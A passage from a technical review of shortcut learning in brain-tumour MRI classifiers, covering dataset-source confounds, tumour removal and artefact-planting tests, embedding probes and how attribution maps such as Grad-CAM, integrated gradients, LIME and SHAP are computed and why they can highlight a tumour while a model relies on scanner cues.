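Some of that accuracy may reflect the disease, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain. In a tumour dataset, an outline can reflect how radiologists chose the slices. Wallis and Buvat described this bias in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*. A probe trained only on the masks, shown as white shapes on black, would show how much of the 84–88% comes from the outline. Any further accuracy would have to come from margins, text, noise or tissue outside the mask.

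### Removing the tumour

Testers can also remove only the tumour. Figshare includes an expert outline of every tumour, so they can replace the pixels inside the outline and check whether the network's prediction changes to "no tumour". If the network still predicts the original tumour type, it is relying on something else in the image. That could be a shortcut, such as the height of the slice, or a real effect of the tumour outside its outline, such as swelling or displaced tissue.

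A black patch is a poor replacement for the tumour because it still shows where the tumour was and how large it was. Inpainting programs instead fill the area with plausible healthy tissue. The program in *Now You Have My Healthy Attention* (2026) uses the healthy opposite half of the brain as a guide. This should help less with pituitary tumours, which usually lie on the midline and so have no matching healthy area on the other side.

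The result is difficult to check because nobody knows what the tissue would have looked like without the tumour. The benchmark for that program scores only the healthy part of the area to be filled, so a high score does not show that the program replaces tumours convincingly. To address this, *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) adds artificial lesions to healthy scans, removes them and compares the brain structures with those in the original scans. It also processes scans of real strokes and checks whether any diseased tissue remains.

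As a control, testers can fill a healthy area of the same size in the same image. If this changes the network's answer as often as removing the tumour does, the filling itself is probably causing the changes. If only removing the tumour changes the answer, the answer depends on the tumour for that image. It may also depend on a shortcut, for example if neither the tumour nor the look the scanner gives the image is enough on its own to produce the answer.

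### Planting an artefact

In an artefact test, testers who suspect that a black border makes a network predict "meningioma" can add that border to glioma images and count how many answers change to "meningioma". They should also test a border of the same size that is not linked to any class. If both borders have the same effect, the network may simply be reacting to an unfamiliar image or to the loss of the tissue they cover.

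Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data to find out whether networks will learn it. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) did this with real breast MRI scans from a single institution. In one version of the training and validation data, all the tumour slices came from 1.5-tesla scanners and all the tumour-free slices from 3-tesla scanners. In another, slices were turned upside down so that their orientation was linked to whether they showed a tumour. The test set of 150 other patients had no such link.

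| Property linked to the class | Network | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 600 training patients | ResNet-50 | 76% | 82% |
| None, 600 training patients | ViT-B/16 | 79% | 82% |
| Field strength | ResNet-50 | 99% | 52% |
| Field strength | ViT-B/16 | 99% | 55% |
| Orientation | ResNet-50 | 100% | 52% |
| Orientation | ViT-B/16 | 100% | 52% |
| Type of surgery | ResNet-50 | 70% | 74% |
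| Type of surgery | ViT-B/16 | 75% | 77% |

Won and colleagues report that the networks labelled all 1.5-tesla images as tumours and all 3-tesla images as tumour-free. In another experiment, the networks classified slices by orientation instead of disease. The team repeated both experiments ten times with different patients. Each time, validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few rounds of training, while test accuracy stayed around 50%.

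The field-strength experiment is particularly relevant to brain scans, because field strength affects the whole image in a way people cannot see. Blanking the background would not remove this cue, and a heatmap centred on the tumour could not rule out that the network used it. The type of surgery had much less effect, even though it was also linked to the class throughout the training data. Networks do not use every confounded property, perhaps because some leave only faint traces in the image.

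These networks were trained on data in which field strength or orientation always predicted the label. The correlations in real datasets are usually weaker, although the rule "Br35H means no tumour" is right for 95% of the Kaggle training images. The experiments show that networks can learn such shortcuts, but a particular brain-tumour classifier still has to be tested to find out whether it has learned one.

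Validation accuracy did not reveal the problem because the validation data had the same planted cue as the training data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) avoids this by balancing the cue across classes in the validation and test data. The cue is noise or small squares added to skin photographs and chest X-rays, and it is linked to the class only in the training data. A network that relies on it therefore does badly in validation.

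### Swapping the scanner style

Testers can check for a scanner cue by changing an image's sharpness, noise or contrast to resemble another source. For example, reducing a 512-pixel tumour image to 225 pixels before the usual resizing imitates the loss of detail in a smaller file. If the tumour is still clearly visible but the network gives a higher probability of "no tumour", this would suggest that the network uses sharpness.

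More complicated changes require a generative model. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses one to change the view in chest X-rays, which is the direction from which the image was taken. The study trained classifiers on deliberately biased data, then compared their predictions on original, altered and control images. In the more biased classifiers, AUC on the altered images fell towards chance, while AUC on the originals declined more gradually. Testing only on the original images would therefore have understated how much the classifiers relied on the view.

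A generator can learn the same confounding as a classifier. If nearly all its Br35H examples are tumour-free, it may learn to remove tumours when making an image look like Br35H. The classifier would then be right to change its answer. Testers can reduce this risk by training the generator on a single class and checking that tumours remain in the altered images. They should also pass images through the generator without changing their style, to see whether the processing alone affects the classifier's answers.

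### Predicting the source from embeddings

Asare used linear probes to tell Figshare tumours from SARTAJ tumours, with 82.3% to 86.4% accuracy. The test left out tumour-free images; including them would have made the task easier. Of the 860 tumour images, 614 came from Figshare, so always answering "Figshare" would be right 71.4% of the time. The probes made 38% to 52% fewer errors than this rule would.

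Tumour type alone cannot explain this, because Figshare supplies most of the images of each type. But image contrast might, because only SARTAJ includes T2 and FLAIR images, and registering that difference should help a model classify tumours. The probes also leave out Br35H, the source most closely linked to "no tumour", so they do not show how well the embeddings distinguish Br35H tumours from tumours in other datasets. That comparison would be more relevant to the shortcut.

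A successful probe also doesn't show that a network learned to recognise the source. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) used probes to identify which of six centres a brain scan came from. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.948 on a network already trained on brain scans and 0.956 on an untrained copy with random weights. A probe given only the scans, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values, scored 0.95. Rahbar therefore recommends repeating every probe on an untrained network and on the raw images. Asare's source prediction included neither control.

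Whether a network uses the source depends on what its last layer does with the embedding. Suppose an embedding has two numbers: $h_1$ measures the tumour, and $h_2$ is 1 for images from Br35H and −1 for all others. Let the score for "tumour" minus the score for "no tumour" be

$$m = 3h_1 + a\,h_2$$

A probe can identify the source from $h_2$ perfectly, whatever the value of $a$. If $a = 0$, the source has no effect on the answer. If $a = -4$, a tumour image with $h_1 = 1$ gets $m = 7$ when it comes from another dataset but $m = -1$ when it comes from Br35H, so the network misses the tumour.

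Researchers can test this by removing the source information from the embeddings and running the last layer again. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction that the probe uses, scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Removing the source directions may take several rounds, because a new probe can often still predict the source from another direction. Removing the same number of random directions provides a control. If the network's answers change only when the source directions are removed, the network relies on something in them. But if class and source are confounded, those directions may also contain real evidence of a tumour.

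*ICON decomposition* (2026) also tries to distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses. It adds images of a microscope lens to some melanoma photographs in the training data, then tests the trained network for the lens and for a timestamp that was absent from the training data. The method assigns more importance to an artefact the more the network relies on it, and near-zero importance to artefacts the network did not learn.

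### Images whose source and class disagree

When a cue and the disease usually point to the same answer, accuracy cannot show which one a network follows. A cue-conflict test uses images in which they point to different answers. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks trained on images in which texture strongly predicted the class were highly accurate when texture and class matched, but often failed when the two disagreed or the texture was missing. Lowering the quality of the images did not reliably prevent the shortcut, because the degraded texture could still predict the class.

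In the Kaggle composite, the 96 test tumours traced to Br35H present such a conflict. EfficientNetV2-M misclassified 38 of them (40%). If those errors came from relying on the source, the model should have classified these tumours as "no tumour".

Asare reports accuracy by source and errors by class, but not which wrong labels the Br35H tumours received. The published F1 scores do set an upper limit. For "no tumour", F1 is

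$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of tumour-free images labelled correctly, $FN$ the number labelled as tumours, and $FP$ the number of tumours labelled "no tumour". EfficientNetV2-M has $TP = 400$, $FN = 0$ and $F_1 = 0.972$, which gives $FP = 23$. This is why at least 15 of its 38 errors cannot come from following the source.

The same calculation for all six networks, combined with their sensitivities, also shows where the errors must lie:

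| Network | Errors on the 96 Br35H tumours | Minimum number on the 41 gliomas | Tumours from any source labelled "no tumour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 38 | 30 | 23 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 35–36 | 27 | 18 |
| Swin-V2-S | 40 | 22 | 50 |
| ViT-L/16 | 33–36 | 24 | 9 |
| DINOv2-L | 33–35 | 24 | 13 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 38 | 33 | 23 |

EfficientNetV2-M misclassified only six meningiomas in the whole test set, so it labelled at least 43 of the 49 Br35H meningiomas correctly. But it misclassified at least 30 of the 41 Br35H gliomas. If recognising Br35H images were enough to make it predict "no tumour", it should have missed many more of the meningiomas. The source might still lead it to predict "no tumour" for gliomas that show few signs of disease.

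Doubtful labels are another possible explanation. *XcepFusion for brain tumor detection using a hybrid transfer learning framework* confirms that Br35H itself has only "yes" and "no" labels. If some Br35H images labelled as gliomas actually show meningiomas, a network that classifies them correctly would be marked wrong. Asare also found that all six networks misclassified the same 52 test images, which could result from wrong labels or from a shortcut that all six learned from the same training data.

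ViT-L/16 has the lowest limit on source-driven errors, at 9, and also lost the least accuracy on BDNeuro-MRI. But EfficientNetV2-M lost 2.6 points on this external dataset and MedSigLIP-448 lost 17.8, even though both have a limit of 23. The conflict test would therefore not have predicted which of the two would fail.

Nine tumour-free test images came from SARTAJ, which creates a smaller conflict in the other direction. Three of the networks, including MedSigLIP-448, labelled all nine correctly, but with so few images, their true accuracy on such cases could still be as low as about 72%.

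To help determine whether the networks rely on a source shortcut, specialists could relabel the 41 Br35H gliomas without seeing the original labels or the networks' answers. They would also need to confirm that the images came from Br35H, since Asare traced sources by hash without checking the pixels. If they confirm both the diagnosis and the source, and the networks still answer "no tumour" more often for these images than for similar gliomas from other datasets, a source shortcut becomes much more likely.

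## How attribution maps are computed

Testers who alter an image need to suspect a particular cue before they can change it. Studies of tumour classifiers more often show an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each part of one image by its assigned contribution to a prediction. *MRI-Based Brain Tumor Detection through an Explainable EfficientNetV2 and MLP-Mixer-Attention Architecture* (2025) is typical. It reports 99.50% accuracy on Figshare and concludes from its maps that the model "effectively focuses on relevant regions". Whether a map can support that conclusion depends on what the method calculates, and the common methods calculate different things:

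| Method | What it calculates | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Sum of feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Where are the patterns that raise this class score? |
| Grad-CAM++ | The same sum, with more weight for small active areas | The same, without losing small areas |
| EigenCAM | Strongest common pattern in the feature maps | Where does the network respond most, whatever the class? |
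| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a baseline image and the real one | How much of the change in score belongs to each pixel? |
| Occlusion | Drop in probability when one part is covered | What does the prediction lose without this part? |
| LIME | Simple model fitted to predictions with random parts missing | How much does each part add, close to this image? |
| SHAP | Average effect of adding a part, over all possible orders | What is each part's share of the difference from a typical prediction? |
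| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Class score passed backwards through the layers | How much of the score came through each pixel? |

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with feature maps and gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the score changes when the value in that cell rises slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, defined the method:

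1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \ldots$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class $c$ and compute the gradient of its score $z_c$, before the softmax, for every cell.
3. Average the gradients over the $N$ cells of each feature map to get its weight $\alpha_k$.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and replace negative totals with zero.
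5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with 2 × 2 cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the glioma score, let the gradients be 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the first map and −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 in the second. Their averages are $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.25$, so the weighted sum is

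$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Replacing the −1 with zero leaves 2 and 0.5 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. On a 224-pixel image, each of the four values covers a square of 112 × 112 pixels. Bilinear interpolation then blends neighbouring values to turn the four squares into a smooth map.

The two bottom cells look the same in the finished map, although the network detected nothing at the bottom left and a pattern that lowers the glioma score at the bottom right. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values to show only what supports the chosen class. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

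Some networks average each feature map into one number and compute the class scores directly from those averages. Before step 4 removes the negative values, the weighted sum in these networks splits the class score exactly between the cells, apart from a constant. In other networks the weights are only an approximation, because they are calculated as if the later layers simply added up their inputs.

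### Grad-CAM++ and EigenCAM

Averaging gradients over a whole feature map can make small areas fade. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each. The maps detect different parts of an object and have 15, 4 and 2 active cells. If the gradient is 1 in active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest part almost disappears from the result, as a small pituitary tumour might.

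Grad-CAM++ gives every cell its own factor $a^k_{ij}$ and counts only positive gradients:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Bigr)$$

Here $Y_c = e^{z_c}$. If the later layers only add up values and replace negative ones with zero, the general formula for the factors reduces to

$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g\,s_k}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $z_c$ at that cell and $s_k$ is the sum of all values in the feature map. Take two maps that have a gradient of 0.5 everywhere and a value of 1 in each active cell. The factor is 1/12 for a map with 20 active cells and 1/3 for a map with two, so the smaller area gets four times the weight.

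EigenCAM uses neither gradients nor a class score. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, arrange the feature maps in a matrix $O$, with a row for each cell and a column for each map. They then find its first principal component $\mathbf{v}_1$, the mix of feature maps that accounts for most of the activity, and compute the map as $O\mathbf{v}_1$. In the 2 × 2 example, $\mathbf{v}_1$ weights both feature maps equally, and the result is

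$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & 2.8 \\ 0 & 2.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right cell now scores as high as the top-left one, although it counts against glioma. The map for meningioma would be identical.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present this independence as a strength, because EigenCAM's maps hardly changed when they altered photographs just enough to fool a classifier. However, a map that stays the same when the prediction changes cannot explain the prediction. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that EigenCAM does not reflect what each area contributes to the class prediction.

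### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can be misleading. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's value rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as the pixel gets brighter. At a pixel value of 2, the gradient is zero even though the pixel produced the entire score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by starting from a baseline image $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any evidence, usually a black one. They fade gradually from the baseline to the real image $x$ and average the gradients along the way. If $F$ is the network's output for the chosen class, pixel $i$ gets

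$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For the pixel with a value of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full score of 1.

The method also has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(\bar{x})$$

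The attributions for all pixels add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and recommended checking that it does. Asare used 32 steps from a black baseline.

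The baseline affects which pixels can receive attribution. Where a pixel has the same value as the baseline, $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero and so is the attribution, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore rejects a black baseline for skin cancer, because it would give dark lesions almost no importance. Brain tumours pose the same problem. If a tumour has a bright rim with a value of 0.9 and a dark centre of 0.05, a black baseline gives the rim 18 times as much attribution as the centre for the same average gradient.

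Setting a network's input to zero usually produces a grey image rather than a black one, because developers usually subtract an average brightness from images before the network receives them. A four-class network cannot give a black image a probability near zero for every class, since the four probabilities must add up to 1. If it gives the black image a "no tumour" probability of 0.90 and a healthy brain 0.98, the map for the healthy brain accounts for only the difference of 0.08.

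*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* proposes an alternative, expected gradients, which uses many images from the dataset as baselines and averages the results. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that these images have unrelated anatomy, so fading between them and the real image produces implausible images along the way. It argues that black, blurred and noisy baselines are also implausible as medical images, and proposes a counterfactual baseline, which is a version of the same scan without the disease. Creating this baseline for a tumour scan requires a program that can remove the tumour convincingly.

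### Removing parts: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion directly measures how hiding part of an image changes a network's prediction. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to find out whether a network was recognising an object or its surroundings. When the square hid a dog's face but not its ball, the prediction changed from the breed to "tennis ball". Asare used a grid of 14 × 14 patches to explain the combined prediction of six networks, which takes 196 × 6 = 1,176 predictions for each image.

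LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes several parts at once. A program divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random selections of them. The network classifies each altered image. LIME then fits a simple model $g$, in which every visible superpixel adds a fixed amount, by minimising

$$\sum_{s} \pi_s\,\bigl(f_s - g_s\bigr)^2$$

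where $f_s$ is the network's probability for altered image $s$, $g_s$ is the simple model's estimate, and $\pi_s$ is larger for images closer to the original. The fitted amounts become the map.

The way an image is divided into superpixels limits what the explanation can show, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes for scanned documents. If one superpixel contains half a tumour and some of the swelling next to it, both get the same score. The map also depends on which combinations of superpixels are sampled. Asare used 300 altered images, while 50 superpixels have about $10^{15}$ possible combinations, so a second run could produce a different map.

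SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the image as the players and the prediction as the payment. If $M$ is the number of parts and $f(S)$ is the prediction when only the parts in the set $S$ are known, part $i$ gets

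$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average effect of adding the part, taken over every order in which one could add all of them. Suppose an image has two parts, a tumour and the skull next to it, and the network gives these probabilities of meningioma:

| Visible parts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tumour and skull | 0.95 |
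| Tumour only | 0.90 |
| Skull only | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Occlusion gives the tumour 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and the skull 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. For SHAP, the tumour adds 0.80 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.675. The same calculation gives the skull 0.175. The SHAP values add up to 0.85, the difference between the classifier's output with both parts visible and with neither, whereas the occlusion values add up to 0.60. If LIME samples all four versions equally often, its values lie between those of the other two methods, because it gives more weight to images close to the original.

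Occlusion and SHAP differ more when parts of the image can replace each other. If either the tumour or the skull alone were enough for a probability of 0.95, occlusion would give both of them zero, while SHAP would give each 0.425.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine three properties: the values add up to the prediction, missing parts get zero, and a part's value never falls if the network changes so that the part contributes more. Most images have too many combinations of parts to compute exact values, so SHAP programs estimate them. A grid of 196 patches, for example, has about $10^{59}$ combinations.

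Methods that remove parts of an image also need something to put in their place, usually content from other images. Asare used 50 training images. The map then shows how the prediction differs from the average prediction for those images, so choosing different images can change the map.

Even methods with good mathematical properties can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the smaller input, while the Shapley value divides it equally between the two. The researchers call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

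### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it back, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer. In their basic rule, a unit $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

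$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of input $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1, and the negative value marks evidence against the class.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9 and a relevance of 1, the shares are 30 and −29. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* therefore adds 1 to the absolute value of the denominator in the classification layer. In this example, the shares become 2.7 and −2.6, which no longer add up to 1, so some of the relevance is lost.

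Bach and colleagues define relevance propagation by a set of constraints that more than one rule can satisfy, so different rules can produce different maps of the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the maps can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it predicts. They constructed two networks that give the same output for every input and showed that relevance propagation produces different maps for them.

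### Maps for vision transformers

Occlusion and LIME need only the network's predictions, and integrated gradients needs only the network's gradients with respect to the pixels, so all three work on transformers without changes. Grad-CAM and its relatives need feature maps, which transformers do not have in the usual form. A transformer stores a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image, so developers have to put the tokens back into a grid before using Grad-CAM-type methods.

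ViT-L/16 divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image. The last layer computes the four class scores from the class token alone, so the patch tokens output by the final block have no effect on the scores and their gradients are zero. Asare removed the class token from the map and used the patch tokens from the previous block, which still influence the class token.

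DINOv2-L computes its scores from the class token and the average of the patch tokens, so Asare could make its map from the final patch tokens, which form a 16 × 16 grid. But this map leaves out whatever reaches the scores through the class token. In both networks, a token's position in the grid also only roughly shows where its information came from, because every block mixes information between tokens across the whole image.

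### Choices that change the picture

The layer used to compute the map determines how fine the map is. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because it represents complex patterns but still retains their rough locations. Earlier layers have finer grids, but in a network the team tested, maps from those layers distinguished less well between classes.

In Asare's 165 test images with expert outlines, the tumour covers 1.6% of the image on average. That is less than one cell of a 7 × 7 grid:

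| Grid | Share of the image in one cell | Cells that an average tumour would fill |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 2.0% | 0.8 |
| 14 × 14 | 0.5% | 3.1 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.1% | 16.4 |

All three grids produce smooth maps when enlarged, which hides how few values the maps are based on. A highlighted area whose edge seems to follow a tumour may come from a single grid cell.

The map also depends on the class for which it is computed. Asare computed maps for the true class, even when a network had predicted another. If a network labels a glioma "no tumour", the glioma map shows what supported the glioma score, but explaining the error requires a map for "no tumour". Even the map for the predicted class may not show why that class scored highest. A feature that raises the glioma and meningioma scores equally appears in both maps but does not affect which of the two scores is higher. Developers can instead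 apply Grad-CAM to the difference between the two scores.

Most programs then rescale each map to its own range:

$$L' = \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Rescaling to the range 0 to 1 turns the values 2, 0.5, 0 and 0 from the Grad-CAM example into 1, 0.25, 0 and 0. A map with values of 0.02, 0.005, 0 and 0 produces the same picture, although its evidence is a hundred times weaker. The brightest spot is always 1, even if nothing in the image mattered much. In a map with negative values, rescaling also moves the neutral point. If the values run from −1 to 3, a pixel with no influence ends up at 0.25 and appears to support the class.

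Ignoring the sign of the attribution values has a similar effect. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the sign in a map of an eye scan, where the edges of lesions had positive values and the interiors had negative ones. Asare added up absolute values, which would make both edges and interiors look important.

Colours have no fixed meaning either. Selvaraju and colleagues use red for supporting evidence in their Grad-CAM maps but blue in the occlusion maps beside them. Overlays also distort the map's colours because the scan shows through. Asare's overlays have an opacity of 40%, so each pixel blends 40% map with 60% scan. A map colour with a brightness of 0.5 appears as 0.74 over a bright tumour (0.9) but as 0.32 over dark tissue (0.2). Showing the map beside the scan, with a scale of the original values, avoids both problems.

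### Places, not properties

All these methods assign weights to places in one image, but none identifies which property of a place the network used. Covering a tumour, for example, removes its brightness, texture, position and sharpness all at once. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of superpixels can explain that prediction, because the tone covers the whole image. A scanner also affects the look of the whole image. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise state that their method does not address how features interact or what logic the network follows.

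A map also cannot be used to predict how the network would respond to an image from another scanner, because the calculation doesn't include such an image. Suppose a second scanner blurs the tumour in the Grad-CAM example, so that the first feature map has a value of 1 at the top left instead of 4. With the same weights, the support for glioma there falls from 2 to 0.5. The map of the original image would look the same whether or not blurring had this effect on the network.

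## Why a map can show the tumour when the model uses a shortcut

Papers on tumour classifiers often conclude that a network uses the tumour because the map highlights it. *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) does this with one correctly classified image per class. The network scored 90.6% on 1,600 test images from the Kaggle composite. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the mass in a glioma, the attachment to the brain's outer membrane in a meningioma, and the bony hollow around the pituitary gland in a pituitary tumour. The paper concludes from these maps that the network learned "clinically meaningful, anatomically grounded representations rather than spurious artifacts".

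Gupta and Gupta draw the same conclusion about ShuffleNetV2, their most accurate network in cross-validation. They take its maps as a sign that its predictions are based on the tumour and not on "background or skull artifacts". But ShuffleNetV2 scored 32 points lower on the held-out dataset. Pant and colleagues also report that their maps show predictions "driven by tumor-relevant regions".

Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that attending to the right regions does not guarantee robustness to a new data source. However, their maps and their held-out score of 66.2% probably come from different networks. They mapped the version that did best on familiar data, but the score belongs to a version trained without the held-out dataset. Mapping that second version on the images it got wrong would be a more direct test.

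Another of their networks, the attention CNN, also had maps concentrated on tumours. Gupta and Gupta took this as a sign that it had learned which part of the image to use. With duplicates removed, this design was the least accurate of the six, both in cross-validation and on the held-out dataset.

In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, Gupta and Monga (2026) found that the maps highlighted plausible regions for all four classes, but they state that this does not rule out reliance on spurious correlations. Asare likewise writes that a plausible heatmap is not evidence that a model relies on the lesion.

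### A classifier that measures the scanner

Suppose an image has 100 pixels. In a brain with a tumour, the 4 tumour pixels have a value of 0.9 and the other 96 have a value of 0.3. In a healthy brain, all 100 have a value of 0.3. Scanner B records these values correctly, while scanner A adds 0.2 to every pixel. All the training images with tumours come from scanner A, and all the healthy ones come from scanner B.

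The model computes the average brightness,

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i$$

and answers "tumour" if the result is above 0.4. It classifies every training image correctly and fails as soon as the scanners change places:

| Brain | Scanner | Average brightness | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | A | 0.524 | Tumour (correct) |
| Healthy | B | 0.300 | No tumour (correct) |
| Healthy | A | 0.500 | Tumour (wrong) |
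| Tumour | B | 0.324 | No tumour (wrong) |

The model's answer depends entirely on the scanner. The next table shows the attribution maps for the tumour image from scanner A. The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, which is always 0.01 because each pixel has a weight of one hundredth in the average.

| Method | Each tumour pixel | Every other pixel |
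|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Occlusion, replacing a pixel with healthy tissue from scanner A | 0.006 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the same brain on scanner B | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The first three maps peak on the tumour. Grad-CAM would give the same values as the first two if the model's only feature map were a copy of the image. None of these maps is wrong, because the tumour does raise the average. But the model's answer depends on the total contribution, which is 0.024 from the tumour and 0.2 from the scanner, about eight times as much. The maps still peak on the tumour because they show the contribution of each pixel, and the tumour adds 0.006 at each of four pixels while the scanner adds 0.002 at each of 100.

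The fourth map isolates the scanner's effect. Its values add up to 0.2, exactly the difference between the two scanners. But the values are the same everywhere, so the map is a single colour, and a reader would probably think it was empty or had failed. Producing it also requires images of the same brain from both scanners, which developers rarely have.

None of these calculations uses the threshold. If the developer raises it from 0.4 to 0.51, the model correctly separates tumours (0.524) from healthy brains (0.500) on scanner A, and replacing the tumour with healthy tissue changes its answer. At 0.4, the same replacement leaves the answer unchanged. All four maps are the same at both thresholds, so none of them can show whether the answer depends on the tumour.

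Real networks are far more complicated than an average. Developers could remove this particular shift by rescaling each slice, but rescaling would not remove a difference in sharpness or in contrast between tissues. The example shows only that a model can use a shortcut while its map is centred on the tumour. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained tumour classifiers behave this way.

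### Cues spread over the whole image

Brightness, noise, sharpness and compression affect every part of an image, so a map has no specific location to highlight. Won and colleagues' networks learned a cue of this kind when classifying breast MRI scans by field strength. Vangala and colleagues separated tumour images from tumour-free ones using file properties, some of which also leave traces throughout the image.

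The classifier that Ahad, Song and Li (2026) describe in *BrainFusionNet* could realistically use such a cue, because all the tumour-free images in their second dataset come from Br35H. They use SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to highlight the regions that contribute to a decision. In a separate analysis, they find that the distribution of pixel intensities in an image affects performance. That distribution is a property of the whole image, so their maps cannot show whether the network uses it to recognise Br35H.

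A network that uses image sharpness as a shortcut can still produce a map that outlines the tumour, because it can measure sharpness only where neighbouring pixels differ. Suppose the brightness changes by 0.6 at the edge of a tumour and by 0.05 between two kinds of healthy tissue, and a scanner that blurs the image halves both differences. If the network adds up such differences to recognise the sharper scanner, a point on the tumour's edge adds twelve times as much to its score as a point between healthy tissues. Its map would trace the tumour, probably along with the skull, although the network is only recognising the scanner.

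A cue from the whole image can also change how strongly a network responds to a tumour. Gupta and Monga's network contains an attention module called CBAM, which Gupta and Gupta also added to three of theirs. One part of the module takes the average and maximum of each feature map over the whole image. It uses these values to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for every map, then multiplies each map by its weight.

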